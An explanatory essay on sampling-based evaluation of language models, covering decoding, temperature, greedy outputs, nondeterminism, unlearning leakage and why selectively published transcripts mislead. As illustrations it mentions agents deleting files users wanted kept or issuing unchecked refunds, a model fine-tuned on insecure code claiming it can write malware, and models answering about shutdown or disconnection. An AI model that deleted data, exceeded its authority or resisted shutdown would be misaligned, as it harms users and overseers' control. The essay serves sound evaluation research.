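# What Sampled Outputs Can Show About a Language Model

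## How weights, decoding and setting define a distribution over outputs

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a great deal of writing to set its weights, a long list of numbers that stay the same while people use the model. A chatbot will usually give different answers to the same question asked twice, because the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text and most products then use those probabilities to draw one at random. A model in a given set-up therefore has a probability distribution over answers, and testers see a finite number of draws from it.

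People mostly want to make claims about the distribution of a model's outputs. A hospital wants to know how often a model names the wrong dose, and a software company wants to know how often its coding agent deletes a file it should have kept. Thirty test conversations are evidence about these frequencies in roughly the way thirty patients are evidence about a drug, and much of the statistics is the same. Some of it is specific to language models, starting with where the probabilities come from.

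### From tokens to whole outputs

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, puts the usual vocabulary at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each step the model uses all the text so far to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. In the tutorial's toy example, a customer-support system has four candidate tokens, which stand for looking up an order, escalating the case, asking a question and denying the request. Scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

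A draw picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again for the next position. This goes on until the draw lands on a special end token or the output hits a length limit. (The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, so a run with the same seed and the same everything else repeats exactly. The distribution describes what to expect before anyone fixes the seed.)

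Write *x* for the prompt and *y* for an output of *m* tokens. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability. It holds for any sequence of random events, so the tokens need not be independent. If the first token has probability 0.6 and the second has probability 0.5 given the first, the pair has probability 0.3.

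The product of token probabilities shrinks quickly as a passage gets longer. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) gives the example of a 50-token passage in which every token has probability 0.9. The passage has probability 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.005. So a long output can be improbable even when each token was by far the most likely choice, and a single appearance of a particular wording carries little information by itself.

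A model might in principle never draw the end token. The probabilities of its finite outputs would then sum to less than 1, a possibility that *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (2023) mentions in a footnote. Length limits make this harmless in practice.

### What decoding does to the probabilities

Decoding is the procedure that turns next-token probabilities into chosen tokens. Its best-known setting is the temperature *T*, which divides the scores before softmax. With *z<sub>i</sub>* for the score of token *i*,

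$$p_T(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Raising each temperature-1 probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling so that they add up to 1 gives the same result. For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then at temperature 0.5 the power is 2. The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum of 0.46 gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution instead. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. Greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, picks that token every time, though the outputs of real systems can still vary a little at this setting.

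Top-p truncation ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, and sets the probabilities of the rest to zero. Top-k truncation instead keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens.

| Setting | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
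| Temperature 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

Because of the zero in the last row, an evaluator studying rare behaviour will never see token C at this point under that setting, however many times they sample. Without truncation, the same weights produce it one time in ten.

Small changes in per-token probability also compound. Suppose that at each step of the 50-token passage above, the remaining 0.1 of probability belongs to one other token. A temperature of 0.5 then raises the probability of the more likely token from 0.9 to about 0.988, and the probability of the whole passage from 0.5% to about 54%.

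*Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) stresses that temperature acts on each token given the tokens before it, not on whole outputs. Lowering the temperature can therefore make the most probable output rarer. Suppose a model opens with "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.4. After "Yes" it has two equally likely continuations, and after "No" only one. The three possible outputs have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so the "No" output is the most probable. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces its probability to about 0.31, because "Yes" is the more probable first token and becomes more so. Applying the same temperature to whole outputs would instead raise the probability of the "No" output to about 0.47. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from the temperature alone whether a given behaviour will become more or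 less common.

In experiments, the size of temperature's effect varied between models. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, sampled repeated answers from two Llama models to school maths problems and to reasoning puzzles set in short stories, at temperatures of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. At higher temperatures, the 8-billion-weight model gave a mix of right and wrong answers to more questions, instead of being nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The 70-billion-weight model was less sensitive to temperature.

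### Agents and their surroundings

An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools. The software around it, called the scaffold, builds each prompt, interprets the model's text as an action such as a web search or a database query, carries out the action and puts the result into the next prompt. The scaffold also controls which earlier messages are included in the prompt and what happens when the model writes a tool call that does not parse.

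For estimating behaviour, the policy should be defined broadly, as the rule that gives the probability of each next output in each context. It consists of the weights together with fixed decoding settings, prompt template and scaffold. The broad definition is useful because changing the temperature or parser can change the probabilities, just as changing the weights can. Papers define the term differently. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the policy with the model's internal parameters. Zhang and colleagues count temperature and top-p among the parameters, and *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) treats the policy as the joint product of the model and the software that interprets its text.

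A run is one complete sampled output or agent trajectory, from the first token to the end. For a chatbot answering one question, the chain rule above already gives its probability. For an agent, the environment contributes too. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a trajectory as an alternating series of observations *o* and model outputs *a*, starting from the task *o*<sub>0</sub>. Write *h<sub>t</sub>* for everything that has happened up to the model's turn *t*, and let the last turn be number *N*. Then

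$$p(\tau \mid o_0) = \prod_{t=0}^{N} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\ \times\ \prod_{t=0}^{N-1} P_{\text{env}}(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Each factor π comes from the policy and is a chain-rule product over tokens. Each factor *P*<sub>env</sub> is the probability that the environment responds as it did. The weights affect which actions the environment responds to, but not how it responds to a given action. A search result or an error message enters the model's context, but the policy does not assign its probability, as *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) notes.

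Suppose the support system from the toy example looks up an order with probability 0.637, and the order database times out on 5% of lookups. The agent pays the refund unchecked with probability 0.4 after a timeout and 0.01 after a normal reply. The probability of an unchecked refund by this route is then 0.637 × (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 0.019. If the database slows down and 20% of lookups time out, this probability about triples, to 0.056, even though the model hasn't changed.

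The weights alone do not determine how often a model behaves in a given way. That rate also depends on the decoding, prompt, scaffold and environment, so a claim like "this model issues unchecked refunds 2% of the time" is incomplete unless it specifies them. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise treats evaluating an agent as evaluating the model and scaffold together. Similarly, in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026), which concerns decisions under partial information, a policy defines a distribution over trajectories only for a particular environment and starting state.

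Evaluators cannot always choose these settings. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude 5 Sonnet no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k, and that any values a user sends have no effect. OpenRouter describes the same change for Claude 4.7 Opus. Evaluators can still sample from such a model and estimate how often it does something, but only with the decoding settings the provider uses, so they cannot test how much the result depends on those settings.

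### Which probabilities can be computed exactly

An evaluator with access to the token probabilities can easily compute the probability of a given string without sampling. The evaluator feeds the prompt and the string into the model together, and a single pass gives the probability of every token given the ones before it. The evaluator then applies the decoding settings at each token and multiplies the resulting probabilities. In practice, people add logarithms instead, because the products get too small to handle comfortably.

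*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) used this method to measure how readily a model reproduces text from its training data. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave a 13-billion-weight Llama 1 model the opening of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. When each token is drawn from the 40 most probable, the exact continuation has probability 0.1431, so the model reproduces it about once in seven tries.

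However, few behaviours of interest consist of a single string, and even copying includes near copies. Two other continuations of the *Gatsby* passage, nearly identical to the original, have probabilities of 0.1477 and 0.0671. Counting them as copies raises the total to 0.3579. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and a passage of 50 tokens, more than 10<sup>12</sup> strings differ from the original in at most two places, and calculating the probability of each would take a separate pass through the model.

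Copying is an easier case because there is an original to compare with. A behaviour like "gives dangerous medical advice" has no such original, so calculating its probability exactly would mean going through every possible output and adding up the probabilities of the bad ones. A vocabulary of |*V*| tokens allows |*V*|<sup>*m*</sup> strings of length *m*. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 allows 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup> outputs of only 20 tokens, about the length of a sentence. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) conclude in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* that without further knowledge about the distribution, sampling is in practice the only way to learn about it.

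The qualification "without further knowledge" matters because search can sometimes recover part of the total probability. Cooper and colleagues extend a small set of the most probable partial continuations, 20 in the standard setting, and add up the exact probabilities of the near copies they find. The sum can miss copies but cannot overcount them, so it is a guaranteed lower bound. On another *Gatsby* passage, the bound was about 0.01, which was 89% of the estimate from 10,000 samples, and it took roughly as much computation as drawing 20 samples. The method relies on memorised text having high probability, so it would find little of a behaviour spread thinly over millions of different wordings.

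Two further obstacles apply to many current models. Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, and these are often hidden from the user but sampled like any other text. The probability of even one short visible answer is therefore a sum over all the workings that could lead to it, which is again infeasible to compute. Companies may also withhold token probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", although GPT-5.1 apparently returned some. *Create chat completion*, a page in OpenAI's technical reference, warns only that support for such options differs by model, particularly for newer reasoning models.

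For an agent, the distribution over outputs also depends on the environment. Nobody can write down the probability that a live website will return a given page on a given day, but sampling only requires running the agent against the website and observing what happens.

### Graders, rates and standard errors

Sampling needs something to decide whether a run shows the behaviour in question. That is the grader, which may be an automatic test, a person or another model. Mathematically it is a function *h* of the run, with *h*(*y*) = 1 if the behaviour is present and 0 if it is not. (Scholten and colleagues also allow values in between, such as the share of a secret that an answer gives away.)

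The per-prompt rate is the probability that a run on one fixed prompt shows the behaviour. In symbols it is the expectation of *h* over the distribution of runs *Y*:

$$p = \mathbb{E}[h(Y)] = \sum_y h(y)\, p(y \mid x)$$

The sum on the right is the one with too many terms. To get round it, draw *n* runs, grade each of them and take the average:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} h(Y_i)$$

Each run's grade has expectation *p*, and the expectation of an average is the average of the expectations, so this estimate also has expectation *p* and is therefore unbiased. The estimate from a particular set of runs may still be well above or below *p*.

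The estimate is unbiased for what the grader measures, which may not be what the evaluator meant to measure. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that ends its run by saying it has booked a flight. A grader that checks the agent's statement and a grader that checks the airline's database for the reservation are different functions *h*, and their rates can be very different. The guide also reports that Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy during a customer-service test. The test scored this as a failure, though Anthropic thought the solution was better for the customer. More runs would have made the estimated failure rate more precise but would not have fixed that problem. If the grader is a language model, it can also give different verdicts on the same run, and *p* then averages over the grader's randomness as well.

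How far the estimate tends to stray depends on the variance, which is the average squared distance of a quantity from its expectation. For a single run graded 0 or 1, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). For the average of *n* independent runs it is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The standard error is the square root of that:

$$\text{SE}(\hat{p}) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Since *p* is unknown, evaluators use the estimate in its place. Suppose 20 out of 100 runs on one prompt show the behaviour. The estimated rate is 0.2, and the variance of a single run is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Dividing by the 100 runs and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.04, which evaluators often turn into a confidence interval, a range around the estimate. The formula doesn't include vocabulary size or output length, so a hundred runs estimate a rate of 0.2 with the same precision whether the model can write a thousand different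 outputs or 10<sup>93</sup>. Sampling therefore works even when there are too many outputs to add up their probabilities.

Most evaluations use many prompts. The overall rate is the average of the per-prompt rates over a stated distribution of prompts. Let the prompt above be one of four with equal weight, and let 100 runs on each give estimated rates of 0.05, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5. The overall rate comes out at 0.2 as well. Its standard error is smaller, about 0.018, because it draws on 400 runs. (To get this figure, add the four values of *p*(1 − *p*)/100, take the square root and divide by 4.)

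The overall rate depends on the prompt weights as well as on the model. If the prompt with the rate of 0.5 makes up 1% of what real users send, and the other three share the rest equally, the overall rate drops from 0.2 to about 0.10 with no change in any per-prompt rate. The 0.018 covers only sampling noise, the variation from run to run on these four prompts. Four other prompts of the same kind would have had different rates, so an evaluator who wants to draw conclusions about that kind of prompt also has to include question noise, the variation from prompt to prompt.

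## Why a single output at temperature zero does not stand for the distribution

Many evaluators set the temperature to zero (greedy decoding) and grade one output per prompt instead of sampling repeatedly. This takes little compute and reduces randomness, but in practice it doesn't remove all of it, so repeating the test can still give a different score. Decoding settings are also part of the policy, so an evaluator who uses greedy decoding is testing a different policy from the one users get at higher temperatures, and the two can behave very differently.

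### What greedy decoding returns

Greedy decoding does not always return the most probable output. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A has three possible continuations, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and B has only one. Greedy decoding picks A and then the continuation with probability 0.4, so it returns a string with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The string that starts with B has probability 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, but greedy decoding misses it because it only compares candidates for the next token.

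Suppose the B string reveals a password. Someone who samples at temperature 1 will see the password in two runs out of five. An evaluator who uses greedy decoding will see the A string every time and report a leak rate of 0%. If the A string contained the password instead, the evaluator would report 100%, although the rate under sampling would be 24%. With exact arithmetic, greedy decoding can only give a rate of 0% or 100% for each prompt.

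The mismatch can be much larger for long outputs. Greedy decoding returns the 50-token passage from the previous section every time, but sampling at temperature 1 produces it only about once in 200 runs. The other outputs might be paraphrases of it or something else entirely, and the greedy output does not show which.

Finding the actual most probable string wouldn't help much. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) treats decoding as a decision with a penalty for each kind of error. On this account, the most probable string is the best choice only if every other string counts as equally wrong, so that a paraphrase is as bad as nonsense. Sampling one token at a time, however, gives an exact sample from the distribution over whole outputs.

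### Information that reappears under sampling

Greedy evaluation is especially risky for unlearning, in which developers try to remove particular information, such as personal data or copyrighted text, from a trained model without damaging its other abilities. Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They asked it questions about the books and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the right keyword. The model appeared to have forgotten the books when judged by its greedy answers.

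They then sampled answers with top-p truncation at 0.9, by default 1,024 per question. For 38% of the questions, the upper confidence bound on the leak probability was above 10%. With 1,024 answers and a 99% confidence level, the bound passes 10% only when about 80 answers leak, so a small sample doesn't explain the high bounds. On those questions, the model gave the supposedly forgotten answer at least once in every 13 tries or so.

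Their second unlearning test gave less dramatic results. It used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, and a small model called Phi-1.5. The score, from 0 to 1, measured how much the wording of the model's answer overlapped with the true one. For four existing unlearning methods, the greedy scores were 0.70, 0.33, 0.32 and 0.22, and the average sampled scores were 0.60, 0.32, 0.31 and 0.21, so the average sampled answer leaked slightly less than the greedy one. The sampled scores had standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.10, so some answers leaked more than the greedy score suggested. Scholten and colleagues summarise leakage by adding two standard deviations to the average, which almost guarantees a figure above the greedy score. Their claim that sampling retrieves "most if not all" of the removed information goes well beyond these results.

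They also gave 100 harmful requests to Phi-1.5, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, and scored the toxicity of the answers with a classifier. On the request they plotted in detail, each model's average sampled answer was more toxic than its greedy answer. Across all 100 requests, greedy decoding again made the models look safer than they were under sampling. These are small, old models, so the gaps may be a different size in current models.

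Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, found the same problem on three unlearning benchmarks and described how it can arise. Where a secret would begin, greedy decoding skips the first sensitive token because another token is more probable. If a random draw does pick the sensitive token, the model then assigns very high probability to the rest of the secret. This is the B branch of the example above, a less likely start followed by a nearly certain continuation.

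One of their questions concerns a news article about Polish bus route 666, which was to be renumbered 669. After unlearning with one method, the model's greedy answer was a disclaimer about the BBC and external websites, and after another method it was the start of a prayer. The researchers sampled 64 answers from each model at a temperature of only 0.2, and the worst answer from each contained 669.

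That example also includes a comparison model labelled "Retrain", which in this field usually means a model trained again without the text in question. Its worst answer out of 64 also contained 669. A model may be able to guess that number from 666, so one hit in 64 tries is weak evidence that the information is still in the weights. Comparing the leak rates of the unlearned and retrained models would be a better test. Reisizadeh and colleagues also report that greedy decoding mostly ranked the unlearning methods in the same order as sampling did. Greedy decoding might therefore have been enough to choose the best method, but not to determine whether the information was gone.

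### Test scores and Miller's argument about noise

Greedy decoding can also change a model's score on an ordinary test of ability. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy scores with the average of 16 to 128 runs sampled at temperature 1 without truncation. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers are now mostly of historical interest.

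| Model | Test | Greedy score | Average sampled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | HumanEval (programming) | 89.6 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | GSM8K (school maths) | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 26.8 | 29.2 |

Greedy decoding scored higher than sampling on most tests, with AlpacaEval the main exception. The gaps were usually small on tests with short or multiple-choice answers. On one set of difficult user requests, the decoding method changed which model scored higher. Qwen2-7B scored 23.7 and Llama-3-8B 23.5 under greedy decoding, but under sampling Qwen2-7B scored 16.1 and Llama-3-8B 18.4.

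Newer results show that greedy decoding can also score lower than sampling. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026), greedy accuracy was 12 to 18 points below sampled accuracy for versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a reasoning model. Greedy decoding led the model into endless repetition, so the paper's main results use sampling at temperature 0.6. For versions of Qwen2.5-Math, the two scores differed by at most 1.7 points. No standard correction converts a greedy score into a sampled one.

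Some evaluators lower the temperature to get a less noisy score, even though they care about the model's behaviour at its normal temperature. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this and gives two examples, both with true/false questions that the model answers with a single token.

In the first example, the probability of a correct answer at temperature 1 is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance of these probabilities, 1/12, is the question noise, which remains however many times the evaluator runs each question. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if that probability was above 0.5 and always gets it wrong if it was below. Half the questions score 1 and half score 0, so the variance between questions is 1/4. On a test of 1,000 questions, this raises the smallest achievable standard error from about 0.9 to 1.6 percentage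 points.

Greedy decoding doesn't reduce the total variance even when the evaluator runs each question only once. At temperature 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and sampling adds an average of 1/6, for a total of 1/4, the same as under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding has turned all of the sampling noise into question noise. The evaluator could have reduced the sampling noise by running each question several times, but can only reduce question noise by adding more questions.

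In the second example, the probabilities are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, so the expected score at temperature 1 is their average, 2/3. Temperature zero rounds each probability to 0 or 1, and three quarters of them are above 0.5, so the expected score becomes 3/4. The variance between questions also rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. With one run per question, the total variance falls slightly, from 2/9 to 3/16, but the score is now about 8 percentage points too high as an estimate of the temperature 1 score, and adding questions won't fix that. The same kind of rounding may help explain why greedy scores were often higher in the comparison by Song and colleagues, although longer answers involve many such choices.

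Miller recommends using the probability of the correct token directly when the answer is a single token and the evaluator can see the probabilities. Otherwise, the evaluator should run each question several times and average the results. He makes an exception for evaluators who want to study the model at a particular temperature, so a company that will run its product at temperature zero should test it at that setting.

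### Why outputs still vary at temperature zero

Computers usually store the numbers inside a language model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so the order of additions can affect the total. With three digits, 1230 + 4 rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 still gives 1230. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 rounds to 1240. Computing a token's score involves adding long lists of numbers, so a different order can change the score slightly.

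*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that parallel hardware is mostly not the reason the order changes in language models. People often blame the hardware because a graphics processor, or GPU, spreads a sum over many cores, and the total could depend on which core finishes first. But a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result, and the computations in a typical model don't depend on which core finishes first.

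The main cause is batching. A server processes several requests together to make better use of the hardware. The low-level routines that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. In a large batch, each core can add up one request's numbers alone. In a small batch this would leave cores idle, so several cores may share a request's sum and then combine their subtotals, which changes the order of addition. Batch size depends on how many people are using the server, so the same prompt can get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times, even though the server would repeat its output exactly if it received the same batch.

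Tiny numerical changes usually make no visible difference, because greedy decoding depends only on which token has the highest score. They can change the output when the top two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and one more ingredient, with "eggs" at probability 0.500 and "butter" at 0.499. A tiny change can put "butter" ahead, and the model then writes the rest of the recipe with butter in it.

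Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to talk about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, using the same prompt at temperature zero and generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

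On an ordinary server, even a greedy output is a draw from a distribution, but this distribution depends on the server's traffic and is a poor guide to the one at temperature 1. The 992 answers don't mean that the model gives "Queens" a probability of 0.992. "Queens" may have been only slightly more probable than the alternative, with the numerical changes seldom large enough to reverse their order.

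Outputs with different wording can still receive the same grade. Joshi and colleagues note that final answers, such as the letter chosen in a multiple-choice test, are often much more stable than the text around them. They also cite work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. An evaluator who runs a test only once with greedy decoding can't tell whether the score would stay about the same or change substantially on another run.

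Batch-invariant kernels are slower than the usual ones. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller model, 1,000 short outputs took 26 seconds with the usual kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one, which is about 60% longer than usual. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, later reduced the extra time to about 34%. The paper also describes LLM-42, which uses the ordinary fast computation, checks the result and redoes the work if the result isn't reproducible. This mostly slows down the requests that need reproducibility. Batch-invariant kernels are now available in both SGLang and vLLM, another such program (*Reproducible by Seed?*, 2026). Evaluators who run open-weight models themselves can turn them on, but those who use a company's service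 depend on what the company offers.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary between repeated runs. They tested four models with 8 to 12 billion weights on four kinds of processor, with batches of 2 to 16 prompts. They ran each configuration 50 times and compared the probabilities of the ten most probable tokens at every position until the outputs diverged. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01% across the 50 runs, while roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%.

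Almost all the large changes were in probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8. The raw scores varied by similar amounts at all probability levels, but after softmax, the same change in score has less effect on probabilities near 0 or 1. For example, with two candidate tokens, raising the score of one by 0.1 changes a probability of 0.5 to about 0.525, but a probability of 0.99 only to about 0.991. The changes grew with batch size and were similar across processors and models, including versions of Google's Gemma 3 with between 270 million and 12 billion weights.

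Fu and colleagues infer that numerical variation could substantially affect text generated at normal temperatures. But they measured probabilities, not how often sampled outputs showed some behaviour. If a token's probability varies by a couple of percentage points around 0.5, and the variations roughly cancel out, they will hardly affect a rate estimated from 100 runs, which has a standard error of 5 points. A consistent shift would matter more, for instance if an evaluator always tested on a quiet server and the public used a busy one. The experiments also used English test questions, one number format and a single processor at a time, so larger systems may behave differently.

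### Reproducible runs and measured spread

Numerical reproducibility doesn't require greedy decoding. Hydari and Iqbal distinguish the seed, which fixes the random draws, from batch-invariant serving, which keeps the probabilities from changing. With both in place on the same hardware and software, an evaluator can exactly repeat a run at temperature 1.

This makes a recent disagreement about reproducibility less deep than it appears. Thinking Machines Lab treats numerical variation as a fault that engineers should fix, both because it wants scientific results that other people can repeat and because reproducibility is useful in training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own sampled answers. If the training program and the program that generates the answers compute slightly different probabilities, the model is in effect learning from the answers of a slightly different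 model. In one of the company's experiments, performance collapsed partway through training when the company ignored this mismatch. Training went smoothly when the two programs matched exactly, but also when the company used a standard statistical correction instead, so exact reproducibility was helpful there but not essential.

Joshi and colleagues, by contrast, claim that "deterministic inference kills" much of what is useful about language models. They argue that single greedy outputs hide rare dangerous answers, make models look more reliable than they are and rule out methods that sample several solutions and take a vote. They prefer "distributional reproducibility", which means that repeated tests give the same frequencies of outcomes even though individual outputs differ. But their definition of determinism includes decoding without sampling, so most of their objections are to greedy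 decoding and apply much less to batch-invariant kernels used with sampling. They also accept that exact repetition is valuable for debugging, for checking that an update hasn't broken anything and for some audits.

An engineer who wants to know why a coding agent deleted a file needs to replay the run in which it happened. To find out how often the agent deletes files, the engineer needs many runs with different seeds, at the temperature customers will use. Repeating one seed 1,000 times on a perfectly reproducible server would give the same observation 1,000 times. If the engineer instead uses 1,000 different seeds and records them, the sample shows the spread of the model's behaviour, and a colleague with the same set-up can reproduce every run.

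## What one run shows and what only many runs can show

One output is enough to support some claims about a model, such as that a coding agent can delete a file. Most claims require many outputs from the same model, and a claim about a training method requires several trained models.

### Claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | A coding agent can delete a file that the user asked it to keep | One run |
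| Rate | It does so in 2% of runs on this task | Many runs on the task |
| Absence | It never does so | No number of clean runs is enough |
| Consistency | A legal chatbot always gives the same filing deadline | Many runs on the same question |
| Diversity | A story generator rarely reuses a plot | Many stories to compare with each other |
| Bias | A recruitment model favours men | Many runs on applications that differ only in the name |
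| Effect of a training recipe | Training on insecure code makes models hostile | Several models trained this way, and many runs of each |

If the record is genuine and complete and the grader is right, one run is enough to show that the agent can delete such files and to refute the claim that it never does. It shows this only for the settings used, because a different setting, such as top-p truncation, could make the deletion impossible.

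To say that a language model can produce a given text is a weak claim, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Without truncation, a model could in principle write any text that fits within its length limit. People who publish an alarming output usually want to suggest that the behaviour is common enough to matter, which is a claim about its rate.

A single run gives a little information about the rate if the evaluator planned exactly one run and reports it whatever happens. If the agent deletes the file in that run, the standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval from 2.5% to 100%. If it leaves the file alone, the interval goes from 0% to 97.5%. Further runs without a deletion lower the upper limit but never bring it to zero. These intervals don't apply to a deletion someone noticed while looking through a month of logs, because the other runs in the logs also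 count toward the rate.

Consistency, diversity and bias are properties of a set of outputs. A single answer can be false or offensive, and a long one can contradict itself, but one rejection of Maria's job application doesn't show bias, because the model may reject half of all applicants at random. An evaluator who suspects bias has to compare rejection rates on applications that are identical except for the name.

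Claims about training recipes need more than one model because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and the same recipe gives different weights each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, cite work by Bui and colleagues in which models with the same accuracy could disagree on 70% of individual predictions when the random seed differed. If an evaluator trains *k* models and runs each one *n* times, the standard error for the recipe's average rate is roughly

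$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{p(1-p)}{kn}}$$

where *p* is the average rate and τ is the standard deviation of the rate between models. Suppose *p* is 20% and τ is 5 percentage points. With 10,000 runs of one model, the evaluator knows that model's rate to within a standard error of 0.4 points, but the standard error for the recipe is still 5 points. With 100 runs on each of five models, it is about 2.9 points, from a twentieth of the runs.

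### Transcripts chosen from many runs

Researchers usually publish a transcript because it is striking. Hägele and colleagues reproduce a series of answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to a multiple-choice question about being disconnected, and the model switches between A and B on almost every run. They say they chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the dataset. The example proves that the model's answers can vary this much on a question of this kind, but its answers to a typical question would vary much less.

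In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) also acknowledge that the answers they quote are not typical. They asked a model that had learned to write insecure code how it differed from a standard AI assistant. In one run it said it could generate malware, and in another it said it was specially designed to help with romance writing. The researchers warn that neither accurate nor absurd answers were common, and that most were vaguely misaligned or simply normal.

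A team that chooses which transcript to publish can find examples of rare behaviours as well as common ones. Suppose it runs a prompt 1,000 times and publishes the worst result. If the bad behaviour has a rate of 50%, the team is practically certain to find an example. If the rate is 0.3%, the chance of finding at least one is still 95%. The transcript therefore barely helps a reader tell the two rates apart. The reader needs to know how many runs and prompts the team tried and how it picked the transcript it published.

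A chosen transcript still shows that the behaviour is possible. It also shows how it happens, such as which command deleted the file and what the agent wrote beforehand. Other evaluators can use these details to build a grader and count similar cases. If the team reports that three out of 1,000 runs went this way, the transcript is an example of behaviour whose rate has been measured.

### Bias and variance in a model's errors

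A model that answers differently from run to run still has a stable disposition in a thin sense, because its probability of giving each answer stays fixed as long as its policy and surroundings do. But people who say that a model "wants to avoid shutdown" mean that it works towards the same end in run after run. If it resists shutdown in half its runs and welcomes it in the other half, that description can be a poor one even if the 50% rate is stable.

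Hägele and colleagues asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They split a model's error into bias, which remains after averaging over many runs, and variance, which changes from run to run.

The split is easiest to see in their coding experiments. Suppose an agent attempts the same programming task many times, and its code passes a particular test in a share *q* of the runs. Score each pass as 1 and each failure as 0, with 1 as the target. The average squared error is then 1 − *q*, and it splits as follows:

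$$\underbrace{1-q}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(1-q)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{q(1-q)}_{\text{variance}}$$

Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance. For a set of questions or tests, they add up the variances and the errors separately before dividing:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

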